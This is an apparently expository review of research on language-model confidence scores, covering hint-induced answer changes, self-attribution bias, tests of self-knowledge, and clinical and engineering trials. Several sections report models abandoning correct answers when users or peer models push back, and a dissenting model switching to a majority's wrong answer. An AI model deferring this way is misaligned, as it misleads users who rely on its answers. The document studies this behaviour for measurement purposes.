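Multiplying every score by the same number ruins the calibration but preserves the order. The AUROC would stay the same with unlimited hints, but with only a few it falls, because the scores are closer together and chance matters more. Suppose right answers have an s of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.7. If d is 0.5, their expected scores fall to 0.45 and 0.35. The AUROC then drops from 0.78 to 0.62 with five hints, and from 0.95 to about 0.74 with twenty. Recalibrating on marked answers would fix the level of the scores, but only more hints would restore the ranking. If the model defers to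 every hint, all scores are 0 and the answers can't be ranked.

Deference may also depend on the hint rather than being random. If a model always follows the same two of five hints, whatever the question, those two don't help rank the answers, and the other three rank them as before.

Kim and Khashabi varied the form of the challenge, which gives a rough check on this reasoning. The table averages their results over eight models. The AUROC uses the same formula as for FlipFlop and counts only changes to the suggested answer.

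| How the rival answer appeared | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone, in neutral wording | 16% | 32% | 0.58 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% | 0.61 |
| With the other model's full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 0.61 |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% | 0.59 |
| Both answers side by side | 31% | 56% | 0.62 |

The share of right answers that the models gave up varied from 16% to 76%, while the AUROC stayed between 0.58 and 0.62, so deference here mostly changed the level of the scores. But these AUROCs probably overstate how well induced consistency would work. Most misleading hints don't name the correct answer, but the challenge always did when a model was wrong, so some of the changes show that the model recognized the correct answer.

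The last row is a remedy that Kim and Khashabi tested. They put the question and both answers into a single prompt and asked the model to choose the more accurate one, with no user taking a side. Compared with a rebuttal with the same reasoning, this made seven of the eight models less likely to switch, but made GPT-4o mini more likely to. They recommend this single prompt to users who want to correct a model. It ranked answers barely better than "Are you sure?" with a rival answer.

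Deference that differs between questions is a more serious problem, because it changes the order of the scores. In the FlipFlop experiment, the models gave up 27% of their right answers on science exam questions and 49% on legal ones. Huang and colleagues measured GPT-4o-mini's robustness at 84% on general facts and 43% on medical research. In a mixed set of questions, many right medical answers could therefore score below wrong answers about general facts. Recalibrating all the scores together can't fix this.

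The form of an answer can also affect whether a model changes it. In the FlipFlop experiment, 95% of GPT-4's changes on yes-or-no questions about contracts were from "no" to "yes". This may partly reflect how often it first answered "no". If the rest is a bias toward "yes", a "no" will look less secure than a "yes" that the model is equally sure of. Comparisons of induced consistency scores are safest within one model, one set of hints and one kind of question.

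### Hiding the model's first answer

The FlipFlop experiment always left the model's first answer in view. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of showing or hiding that answer in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a model with public weights, to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt repeated the exchange, either with the model's answer or with "xx" in its place. It also described another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, whose advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blanked out. The researchers invented the other model, so they could combine any advice with any stated accuracy. They tested 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations.

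They compared the model's confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities, with what Bayes' rule prescribes. If the model starts with confidence p and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, the new confidence should be

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

The table shows four of the conditions. Positive numbers in the last column mean overconfidence in the first answer.

| First answer | Advice | Answers changed | Confidence compared with Bayes' rule |
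|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | None | about 12% | 0.00 |
| Shown | None | 0% | +0.21 |
| Hidden | Opposing | 85% | −0.30 |
| Shown | Opposing | 39% | +0.09 |

Showing the model its own answer made it too confident in that answer, and showing it an objection lowered its confidence too much. A challenge within a conversation combines these two opposing biases. Induced consistency removes the first bias, because the hinted prompt doesn't contain the model's first answer, so nothing offsets the second. The most similar condition is in the third row, where confidence was on average 0.30 too low.

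The model's confidence still predicted whether it changed its mind. When its answer was hidden and the advice opposed it, the model almost always switched if its confidence was below a threshold and rarely switched if it was above. By Bayes' rule, this threshold should equal the adviser's accuracy, but it was 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96 for advisers with 50%, 60% and 70% accuracy. The model was right to resist more when it was more confident and to give more weight to better advisers. But at 70% confidence, it would usually switch even when the opposing adviser had only 50% accuracy.

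If misleading hints also have such a steep threshold, hints of equal strength will mainly separate answers above one level of confidence from those below it. Two answers on the same side of the threshold will get nearly the same score, even if the model is much surer of one.

When the model's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. Hints for and against an answer therefore wouldn't cancel out.

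Further tests narrowed down why the model tended to keep an answer it could see. In an easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced the model's right answer with the wrong one. The model then changed the answer 75% of the time, compared with 9% when the right answer was shown, so it wasn't simply copying. The bias depended on whose answer it was, and disappeared when the prompt credited the first answer to a different model of similar size. The change rates were then 33% with the answer shown and 31% with it hidden.

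This supports the design of self-probing, which has to show the model an answer but doesn't have to present it as the model's own. When the answer isn't presented that way, the model's extra tendency to keep it seems to disappear. The evidence is indirect, because Kumaran and colleagues measured how often the model switched answers, not how it rated an answer in a separate session. Most of their numbers also come from one fairly small model. GPT-4o and o1-preview, both now old, also switched less often from answers they could see, and *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* describes a similar tendency in tests of 19 models.

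### The same text as the model's own or someone else's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured ratings directly and found an average gap of 18 points between answers placed in the model's message and answers placed in the user's. The gap varied widely between models: it was 35 points for Qwen3-30B and less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. It also appeared on questions that weren't multiple choice, at 10 points on school math and 17 on factual questions.

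The researchers had each model rate its confidence in all four options of every question in turn, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. Depending on how they asked for confidence, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's message. Their proposed remedy, moving the answer to the user's message, therefore removes a good part of the overconfidence but not all of it.

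The result is weaker evidence against deference than they suggest. They reason that a deferential model should rate the user's answer more highly, but the prompt presented a question "with answer" and didn't say that the user believed it, so the model had no opinion to defer to. The model might well rate an answer higher if the user wrote "I think it was 1858. How likely is that to be correct?" than if the answer had the neutral label "Possible Answer", as in the original self-probing prompt.

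The bias seems to raise ratings of wrong answers more than those of right answers, which makes the two harder to tell apart. A uniform increase would harm only calibration. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the correctness of code they had written. The AUROC was 0.99 when the code appeared in a new session as part of the user's message, 0.92 when the model rated the code in its next turn, and 0.89 when it did so in the same turn. Ratings of incorrect code rose more than those of correct code. Rating answers in a new session therefore improves their ranking as well as calibration.

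Khullar and colleagues also found that telling a model it wrote the code had very little effect by itself. The bias was much stronger when the code appeared in the model's own turn. Telling a model that the answer is its own in a self-probing prompt may therefore do less harm than expected, as long as the answer is in the user's message. It is still safer to omit the remark, which serves no purpose.

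Experiments on error correction support the same conclusion. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own output or in text from outside. Models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they corrected in outside text, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. On school math, models used far more words that signal a correction when the error came from outside. Adding such a word, even "But" or "However", after an error in a model's own output led to some of the missing corrections, so the models were able to find these errors but didn't do so unprompted. For this reason, *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues that a model should review its work in a new session, though it doesn't measure the blind spot.

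A new session can't remove every reason for a model to favor its own answers. Khullar and colleagues summarize earlier work that traces part of this preference to familiarity. Models rate text higher when they can predict it easily, and they can easily predict their own output wherever it appears. Pasting an answer into the user's message doesn't change its wording, so this part of the bias should remain in self-probing. The preference extends to text from related models, so a smaller model from the same family is a poor choice for an independent judge.

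## Tests of whether models know their own limits

A confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones without reflecting any self-knowledge. A model's low confidence in an answer about an obscure steamship may reflect a gap in its own knowledge, or only a learned pattern that such questions are hard. Someone who had never used the model could also tell that the question is hard. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) makes the same distinction between one model's confidence and a question's difficulty for models in general. The two often agree, so a test of self-knowledge has to use questions where they differ, such as one that most models get wrong and this model gets right.

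### Training a model to predict its own success

Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced P(True), also trained models to predict, before answering a question, the probability that they would answer it correctly. The researchers called this P(IK), for "probability that I know". They tried having the model write the probability as a percentage, but early experiments were disappointing, so they added an extra output to the model that produces a probability at the last token of the question.

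To get training labels, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times at temperature 1. If 20 answers were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then trained the whole model, along with the new output, to predict these labels. P(IK) is therefore a trained score from inside the model, and a chat user can't get it from the text alone.

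The table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) separated questions it usually got right from the rest, measured by AUROC. The second column is for a model trained on trivia alone, and the third is for one trained on every task listed except GSM8K.

| Questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
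| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| Lambada (missing word in a story) | 0.606 | 0.853 |

Training on trivia helped with every other task, though only slightly with Lambada and GSM8K. The arithmetic result is less impressive than it looks, because the size of the numbers probably shows how hard a sum is.

Calibration transferred badly to new tasks, where P(IK) was mostly too low. On Lambada it was low for almost every question. Training on four tasks fixed the problem on Lambada but made the model overconfident on GSM8K, which was not among the four.

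### Source texts and hints

P(IK) also rises when the prompt contains relevant information, although Kadavath and colleagues trained it only on questions without accompanying text. The model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Adding articles also raised the average P(IK) across TriviaQA, and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

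The researchers then added hints to GSM8K problems. The hints were full or partial worked solutions, whereas induced consistency uses rival answers. P(IK) generally rose as the hint revealed more of the solution. Hints that led to a wrong answer produced a lower P(IK) than hints that led to the correct one, though they still partly misled the model. Hints written for a different problem lowered P(IK).

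So P(IK) reflects more than the subject of the question. But an outsider who saw an article naming Idaho would also think the model more likely to answer correctly, so these results don't show that the model has special knowledge of itself.

### Questions that only one of two models gets right

To test for self-knowledge, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design. They trained model A on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to predict whether it would answer trivia questions correctly. The test set included 650 questions that only A got right and 826 that only B got right.

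| Questions | Average P(IK) from A | Average P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A was right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B was right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it got right than on those that only the other model got right. If P(IK) measured only how hard a question looks, the same set should look easier to both models, so P(IK) must contain some information specific to each model. The gaps are small, at 0.055 and 0.068, and A's average was below 0.5 even on questions that A got right and B got wrong.

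The information might still come from the training labels. For example, if A's extra passes over the high-quality data made it strong in history, it could learn from the labels to give history questions high P(IK) scores. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes this as classifying a question's subject, which is not self-awareness. Anyone with a record of A's right and wrong answers could learn the same pattern.

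A second experiment addressed this by training both models on the same record. If A has inside information about itself, it should learn to predict A's success better than B does, even though B sees the same labels. These are the AUROCs:

| Model whose success is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| B | 0.872 | 0.846 |

B had an advantage in predicting itself, but A had none, so the researchers called the result mixed. One explanation is that B is a slightly better predictor in general, which would help it on both rows. Averaging the two differences cancels that effect and leaves a self-advantage of (0.000 + 0.026)/2 = 0.013. With only one pair of models, a difference this small could easily be noise.

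### The same test on larger models

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the cross-training test with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B on MMLU. In one version the predictor saw only the question, as with P(IK). In the other it also saw the answer, as with P(True). The scores are again AUROCs:

| Model predicted | Predictor sees | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other |
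|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Question | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama | Question | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen | Question and answer | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Question and answer | 0.788 | 0.875 |

When both models were shown Llama's answers, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging them. Xiao, Patil and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers. Qwen got 83.5% of the MMLU questions right, compared with 78.3% for Llama.

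They conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. For the question-only test, they emphasize accuracy, which hardly differed between the predictors. But accuracy is a poor measure here, because Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and always predicting success would have done about as well.

Averaging the AUROC differences, as with models A and B, gives the large pair a self-advantage of about 0.01 when the predictors saw only the question. Two pairs of smaller models in the same study had 0.005 and 0.009. When the predictors also saw the answer, the average became negative, at −0.017 for the large pair and −0.014 for a small one. These differences are tiny, but the sign change makes sense. A model may have a little information that other models lack about which facts it can recall, but once it has produced a wrong answer, it is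 likely to rate that answer as plausible.

Training could have hidden a natural advantage that models have in predicting their own correctness, so the researchers also had five small models predict their own and each other's correctness without any training. The average AUROC was 0.685 when models predicted their own correctness and 0.694 when they predicted another model's. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five models, including itself, but it predicted its own correctness less well than that of the other four.

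### Looking only where models disagree

Models tend to get the same questions right, which can make self-knowledge hard to detect. If Llama has information about whether it will succeed, and Qwen usually succeeds on the same questions, that information will also predict Qwen's success.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) removed this overlap in *Masked by Consensus* by examining questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. On the full question sets, classifiers using that model's own activations generally did no better than those using another model's. On the questions where only one model was right, they did slightly better for factual questions but no better for math.

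On TriviaQA questions that only one of two models answered correctly, classifiers using a model's own activations predicted its correctness better than those using the other model's, by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC across four models. Ashuach and colleagues describe this gap as about 5%, meaning about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect score, not five points of AUROC. Their figures imply that the classifiers using a model's own activations had AUROCs of only about 0.48 to 0.57, which is close to guessing. The test also makes prediction harder from the outside model's activations, because any sign of that model's own success points to the other's failure. A model's activations do seem to carry some private information about its factual recall, but not much.

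The difference between facts and math is plausible, because whether a model can recall a particular fact depends on its training, while the difficulty of a math problem can largely be judged from the problem itself.

This private information is of little use to a text-only user unless it affects the confidence that the model writes. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether it does with 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked each model for a yes-or-no answer on whether it could solve each question in six benchmarks of facts, law, math and scientific code. They then compared the models in pairs. If the answers reflect private information, then when Claude answers yes and Gemini answers no, Claude should outperform Gemini on that question more often than its overall accuracy would suggest.

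The difference in confidence was only very weakly related to the difference in performance, and the relationship disappeared once Moran and Whiting allowed for one model being better overall. On factual questions, the models mostly seemed to agree on which questions were harder, but differed in how hard a question had to be before they said no. Moran and Whiting conclude that Claude's self-assessments describe Gemini's performance about as well as Claude's own.

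Math seemed to be an exception, but only when one model in the pair was a reasoning model. The reasoning models tried to solve each problem before saying whether they could. That may be a good way to get a confidence score, but it isn't advance knowledge of their limits.

A yes-or-no answer also leaves out how confident the model is. Two models that are 60% and 95% sure may both answer yes, and the comparison then counts them as equal. The study could therefore have missed an advantage as small as the one in *Masked by Consensus*.

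### Predicting an answer is easier than predicting its truth

The best evidence for self-knowledge comes from tests of whether models can predict what they will say. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict simple properties of their own replies, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They then trained a second model to predict the first, using the same record of the first model's behavior. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%.

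This advantage is far larger than any found in the studies of correctness. More training data didn't remove it, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35%. Because each model was better at predicting itself, a difference in capability can't explain the result.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts a property of its reply by simulating the reply internally and then working out the property. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, and why the ability carries over poorly to confidence. A model can simulate answering "1858" and report that the second character is 8, but simulating the answer doesn't show whether the ship floated that year.

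The advantage also disappeared on a task close to induced consistency. The researchers trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would change its answer after a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for two models with 8 billion parameters. When both were trained on the same claims about how one of them responds to changed prompts, the other predicted that model's behavior as well as the model itself did.

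Evidence on behavior since then is divided:

- Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without special training were on average better than others at predicting their own behavior, such as the next few words or a choice in an ethical dilemma.
- In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own behavior were more helpful for predicting that behavior than explanations by models from other families.
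- In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models that saw a record of their own past behavior predicted new behavior with a correlation of 0.19, while an outside model with the same record reached 0.28.

Even a successful self-prediction may rely only on the wording of the prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reexamined a test in which models predicted, on a three-level scale, how strongly they would hold to a known fact when the prompt contradicted it. Llama 3 70B had predicted its own level correctly 46% of the time. A simple classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was correct 50% of the time. Evidently some facts are harder to override than others, and this can be detected without looking inside the model.

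### What a model learns from its own record

If models can predict what they will answer better than whether the answer is true, training them to predict their accuracy may mostly teach them to report how settled an answer is. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, found this pattern. They trained ten open-weight models, using a method like P(IK), on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, then tested them on other topics.

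Before training, the models' written confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, a score from an added output had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. On unfamiliar knowledge questions, though, the score correlated more strongly with how concentrated the model's answers were than with how accurate they were. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlations were 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy.

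The two differ most when a model reliably picks the same wrong option. Its accuracy on that question is close to zero, but its trained confidence was often high. On arithmetic, where the test topics were closer to the training topics, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99.

A model that can report how concentrated its answers are has a kind of self-knowledge, since that concentration is a fact about the model. But a user who sees only the model's text can already estimate it by repeating the question. Asking the model for a single number takes fewer calls, but neither method detects errors the model makes every time.

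### Games that avoid asking for a number

Models could be better at predicting their own mistakes than their written confidence percentages suggest. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests this with a method adapted from animal research. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. A model that can predict which questions it will get wrong should pass those to the teammate.

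Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as the question's subject and length, and for some models also for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, the correlation between a model's earlier success on a question and its decision to answer was at most 0.3, and many combinations of model and question set showed no clear effect. Newer models tended to do better. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better of the two players alone, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

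The models also misjudged which questions were difficult for them. Several declined to answer questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, even though they were more accurate than average on the numerical ones.

In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it said before. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more often than after a neutral request to choose again, and none of the simpler strategies he tested explained this. Even the best models changed only about half as often as they should have.

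Neither game included a second model to predict the first one's success. The controls rule out some outside cues, but a second model might have noticed others. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found that most models predict their own success better than chance, though all were overconfident. That study had no outside predictor for comparison either, so these models too could have been judging how difficult the tasks were.

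### Different tests of the same knowledge disagree

If a model had a clear sense of what it knows, different ways of asking should give similar results. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for deciding whether a model knows an answer. The methods included stated confidence, token probability, asking the model whether its answer is right, and adding a "none of the above" option. Each method accepted or rejected each question.

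Agreement between methods was lowest for Mistral 7B on commonsense questions, where stated confidence and "none of the above" led to the same decision on only 7% of the questions. The same two methods agreed on 54% of MMLU questions.

Agreement was as low as 7% mainly because one method accepted nearly everything and the other rejected nearly everything. Two scores can rank questions identically and still lead to different decisions on most of them if their cutoffs are far apart. It therefore helps to check each method's AUROC before deciding that one of them is wrong.

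The same method also gave different results after trivial changes. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test in which a model judges its own answer, a close relative of self-probing, after shuffling the answer options or adding a typo. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the decision to accept or reject the answer stayed the same for only 63% to 71% of the questions after shuffling, and for 75% to 80% after a typo. Some of this inconsistency is not a flaw in the method, because shuffling the options can change the answer that the model is judging. Even so, one accept-or-reject decision from a small model is weak evidence of what it knows.

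### Letting another model do the probing

Someone deciding which of a thousand answers to check first doesn't need to know whether a confidence score reflects self-knowledge or a good sense of which questions are hard, because either can put the likely errors at the top of the list. A sense of difficulty is less useful when all the questions look equally hard, and it is a poor guide for choosing between models. If two models give different answers, one with 90% confidence and the other with 60%, Moran and Whiting's results give little reason to prefer the first.

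Self-probing therefore doesn't have to use the model that gave the answer. A stronger model from a different company is probably the better choice, since it has more knowledge and is less likely to make the same mistake. But if that model is cheap enough to use on every question, it may be simpler to have it answer the questions itself.

A weaker model can also predict whether another model's answers are correct if it has been trained on enough of that model's graded answers. Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models. It judged Llama 3 70B's answers with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). On Qwen3-8B's answers, it scored 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on those answers. The broader training included about eight times as many examples, which may explain part of the gain.

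This method requires thousands of marked answers and takes the score from token probabilities, but a simpler version needs only text. For each new answer, the researchers gave the judge the five most similar questions in the record, along with the model's answers and whether each was right. The judge then wrote its confidence as a percentage. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the examples raised the AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796 for Gemma 3 27B's answers, and from 0.833 to 0.862 for Llama 3.1 8B's. The smaller Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with the examples than without them. If a user already checks some of a model's answers, the results are worth keeping because a capable judge can use them.

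Induced consistency is harder to delegate to another model because the score depends on how the original model's answers change when hints are added to the question. Measuring it directly therefore requires putting the hinted questions to the original model. Another model could learn to predict the changes, as GPT-4o did for Llama, but for most users it would be easier to ask the hinted questions.

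## Trials in medicine, engineering and multi-step tasks

Clinical questions are a harder test for a confidence score than trivia, because several treatments may be reasonable and a doctor may act on a wrong answer. Trials so far have used exam questions, published cases and old hospital records, not live patients. Most compare stated confidence with agreement across repeated answers, and few challenge the model's answer as induced consistency does.

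### Agreement and stated confidence on clinical cases

*Large Language Model Uncertainty Measurement and Calibration for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment* (Savage, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B on 723 open-ended questions. Medical licensing exams supplied 418 of the questions, case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine* supplied 200, and the researchers prepared the other 105. Physicians graded the answers.

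For the agreement scores, each model answered every question 15 times. Either GPT-4 counted the matching answers, or a program measured how similar they were in meaning. For stated confidence, a second call showed the model the question and its answer and asked for a rating from 0 to 100, which is close to self-probing. The table gives the AUROC of the best agreement score for each model:

| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment |
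|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Agreement did best in six of these eight comparisons. Stated confidence was better for Llama 3's diagnoses, and token probabilities were better for Llama 2's treatments. The similarity scores were poorly calibrated because nearly all fell between 0.8 and 1.0, while counting matches gave more realistic numbers. Stated confidence was almost always too high. The prompt may have contributed, since its instruction was to "rate the uncertainty" of an answer on a scale where 100 meant definitely certain.

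Nearly all the scores worked better for diagnosis questions than for treatment questions. Savage and colleagues suggest this is because many treatment questions have several partly correct answers, which is the same problem as a history question with two right answers.

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, tested newer models on 94 multiple-choice cases with ultrasound images. Each model answered every case 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The last three columns show AUROC followed by ECE:

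| Model | Accuracy of first answer | First stated confidence | Agreement | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 / 0.21 | 0.79 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 / 0.18 | 0.74 / 0.21 | 0.77 / 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.71 / 0.34 | 0.67 / 0.30 | 0.68 / 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.63 / 0.36 |

Agreement was clearly better than stated confidence only for Gemini. With 94 cases, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.1, so the other differences could easily be due to chance.

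The combined score multiplies the share of runs that gave an answer by the average confidence stated in those runs. If all 20 runs agree and state 80%, the score is 0.8, whereas Avg-Conf would give 1.0. The correction seems sensible, though some of the improvement in ECE is almost automatic, because multiplying by a number below 1 lowers every score and these models' scores were mostly too high. Han and colleagues also devised the formula using these 94 cases, so it still needs to be tested on others. They found that about ten runs were enough.

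### A good calibration error on easy questions

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked each of six models 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. They used nearly the same two-step prompt as Savage and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average ECE (0.060), followed by GPT-5 (0.063), and GPT-4o had the highest (0.127).

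These figures are much better than those for the ultrasound cases, but the questions were much easier for the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 89% of them right, compared with 49% of the ultrasound cases. A model as accurate as GPT-5 that stated 95% confidence after every answer would have an average ECE of about 0.05, lower than GPT-5's actual ECE. Boie and colleagues do not report AUROC, so their results don't show whether the scores could distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

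Calibration also varied by specialty. Averaged over the models, ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Some of this variation is noise, since each figure is based on only 100 questions per model, but a hospital should still check a score's calibration in the specialty where it plans to use it.

Stated confidence can also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (2026), three older models looked for fractures in children's wrist X-rays. Gemini 1.5 Pro stated 90% confidence for 99.4% of the images. GPT-4o's average confidence was higher when it was wrong (65) than when it was right (56).

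*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) used problems on which a habitual line of reasoning leads to the wrong answer, and found that agreement scores were too high even for the best models tested, including OpenAI's o1. Agreement is also a poor way to choose between models. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (2026), four models each recommended treatments for 107 cancer patients several times. Gemini 3 Pro changed its recommendation least often (12.8% of the time) and GPT-4o most often (30.2%), but GPT-4o matched the hospital team's decision in slightly more cases (78 against 72).

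### Withholding one answer in five

In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) have three copies of a model play medical specialists and answer a question separately. Another call summarizes their analyses, and each copy reads the summary and votes again. The researchers could therefore score the same final answer by agreement among the first votes or among the second.

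With Qwen3-32B on 1,272 licensing exam questions, the final answers were right 83.3% of the time, which leaves about 212 errors. Suppose the system withholds the 20% of answers with the least agreement, about 254, and sends them to a doctor. These counts follow from the reported error rates:

| Answers withheld by | Errors withheld | Right answers withheld | Error rate of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
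| Agreement among the first votes | 108 | 146 | 10.2% |
| Agreement after consultation | 54 | 200 | 15.5% |
| Random choice | 42 | 212 | 16.7% |

With the first votes, the doctor finds one error for about every 2.4 answers checked. With the later votes, the doctor has to check 4.7 answers per error, which is not much better than the 6 needed when choosing answers at random. Even with the better score, about half of all errors go undetected.

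With three votes, the score can only be 1, 2/3 or 1/3, so a simple cutoff is unlikely to withhold exactly 20% of answers, and the calculation has to break ties at random. In practice, the obvious cutoff is to release an answer only when the first three votes are unanimous.

Consultation made the copies agree more often but did not make their agreement more informative. When only the dissenting copy was right, it switched to the majority's wrong answer 59% to 72% of the time, depending on the model and question set. Models show similar deference to users. Anyone using agreement as a confidence score should therefore collect the repeated answers in separate sessions. Voting among five separate answers was also the better way to choose a final answer here. It was right 86.3% of the time and took five calls instead of nine.

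### Challenging a unanimous answer

Separate sessions don't help when every answer contains the same error. Wang, Wang and Yang (*Unanimously Wrong*, 2026) took eight answers to each exam question from Qwen3-8B, a small model. All eight agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them.

The researchers then challenged the unanimous answers, much as induced consistency does. The model wrote search queries for evidence against its answer, a program retrieved medical documents, and the model answered eight more times with those documents in the prompt. Across the tests, wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and right ones 3.3% to 5.5%. So a challenge can expose some errors that repetition alone can't, but most wrong answers stayed the same.

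Wang and colleagues combined this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another. They set a cutoff using answers already marked right or wrong, and released about 55% of the unanimous answers, of which 9.0% were wrong. At those rates, the method would withhold about 333 of all 746 unanimous answers, including 63 of the 100 errors. A doctor reviewing the withheld answers would check 5.3 for each error found, compared with 7.5 if choosing from all 746 at random. The gain is modest given that the procedure needs a document search and at least nine more calls per question.

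### An engineer's two-step check

In 2026, an engineer interested in using language models for critical work such as aerospace ran an informal test with four models: Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast. The questions were about sports, not engineering. For each of eight leagues, from the National Football League to Finnish women's basketball, the models had to look up the number of games in one season and calculate the total playing time.

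Each model answered every question five times, with web search on and each attempt in a new session. The engineer ran the whole set twice, which gave 320 answers. Accuracy was 100% minus the percentage error, and stability was 100% minus the standard deviation as a percentage of the average answer. Averaged over each set of five, stated confidence had almost no relationship with accuracy (R² = 0.02, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). Gemini once stated 90% confidence in an answer that was almost 30% off. Stability was closely related to accuracy, with an R² of 0.94.

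The exceptions were mostly stable but wrong answers, often about obscure leagues. To catch these, the engineer added an easier question, the winning score in the league's final game, and asked it with web search off. The engineer took a refusal to answer as a sign that the model had too little information about the league, and discarded its main answers. This removed 12 of the 64 sets and raised R² to 0.995.

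There were 640 questions of the two kinds in total. The engineer developed the procedure on half of them and tested it on the rest, where the fitted line predicted average accuracy to within 3.6 percentage points. But the test half used the same eight leagues and the same questions, and Grok was its only new model, so the test provides little evidence about other subjects.

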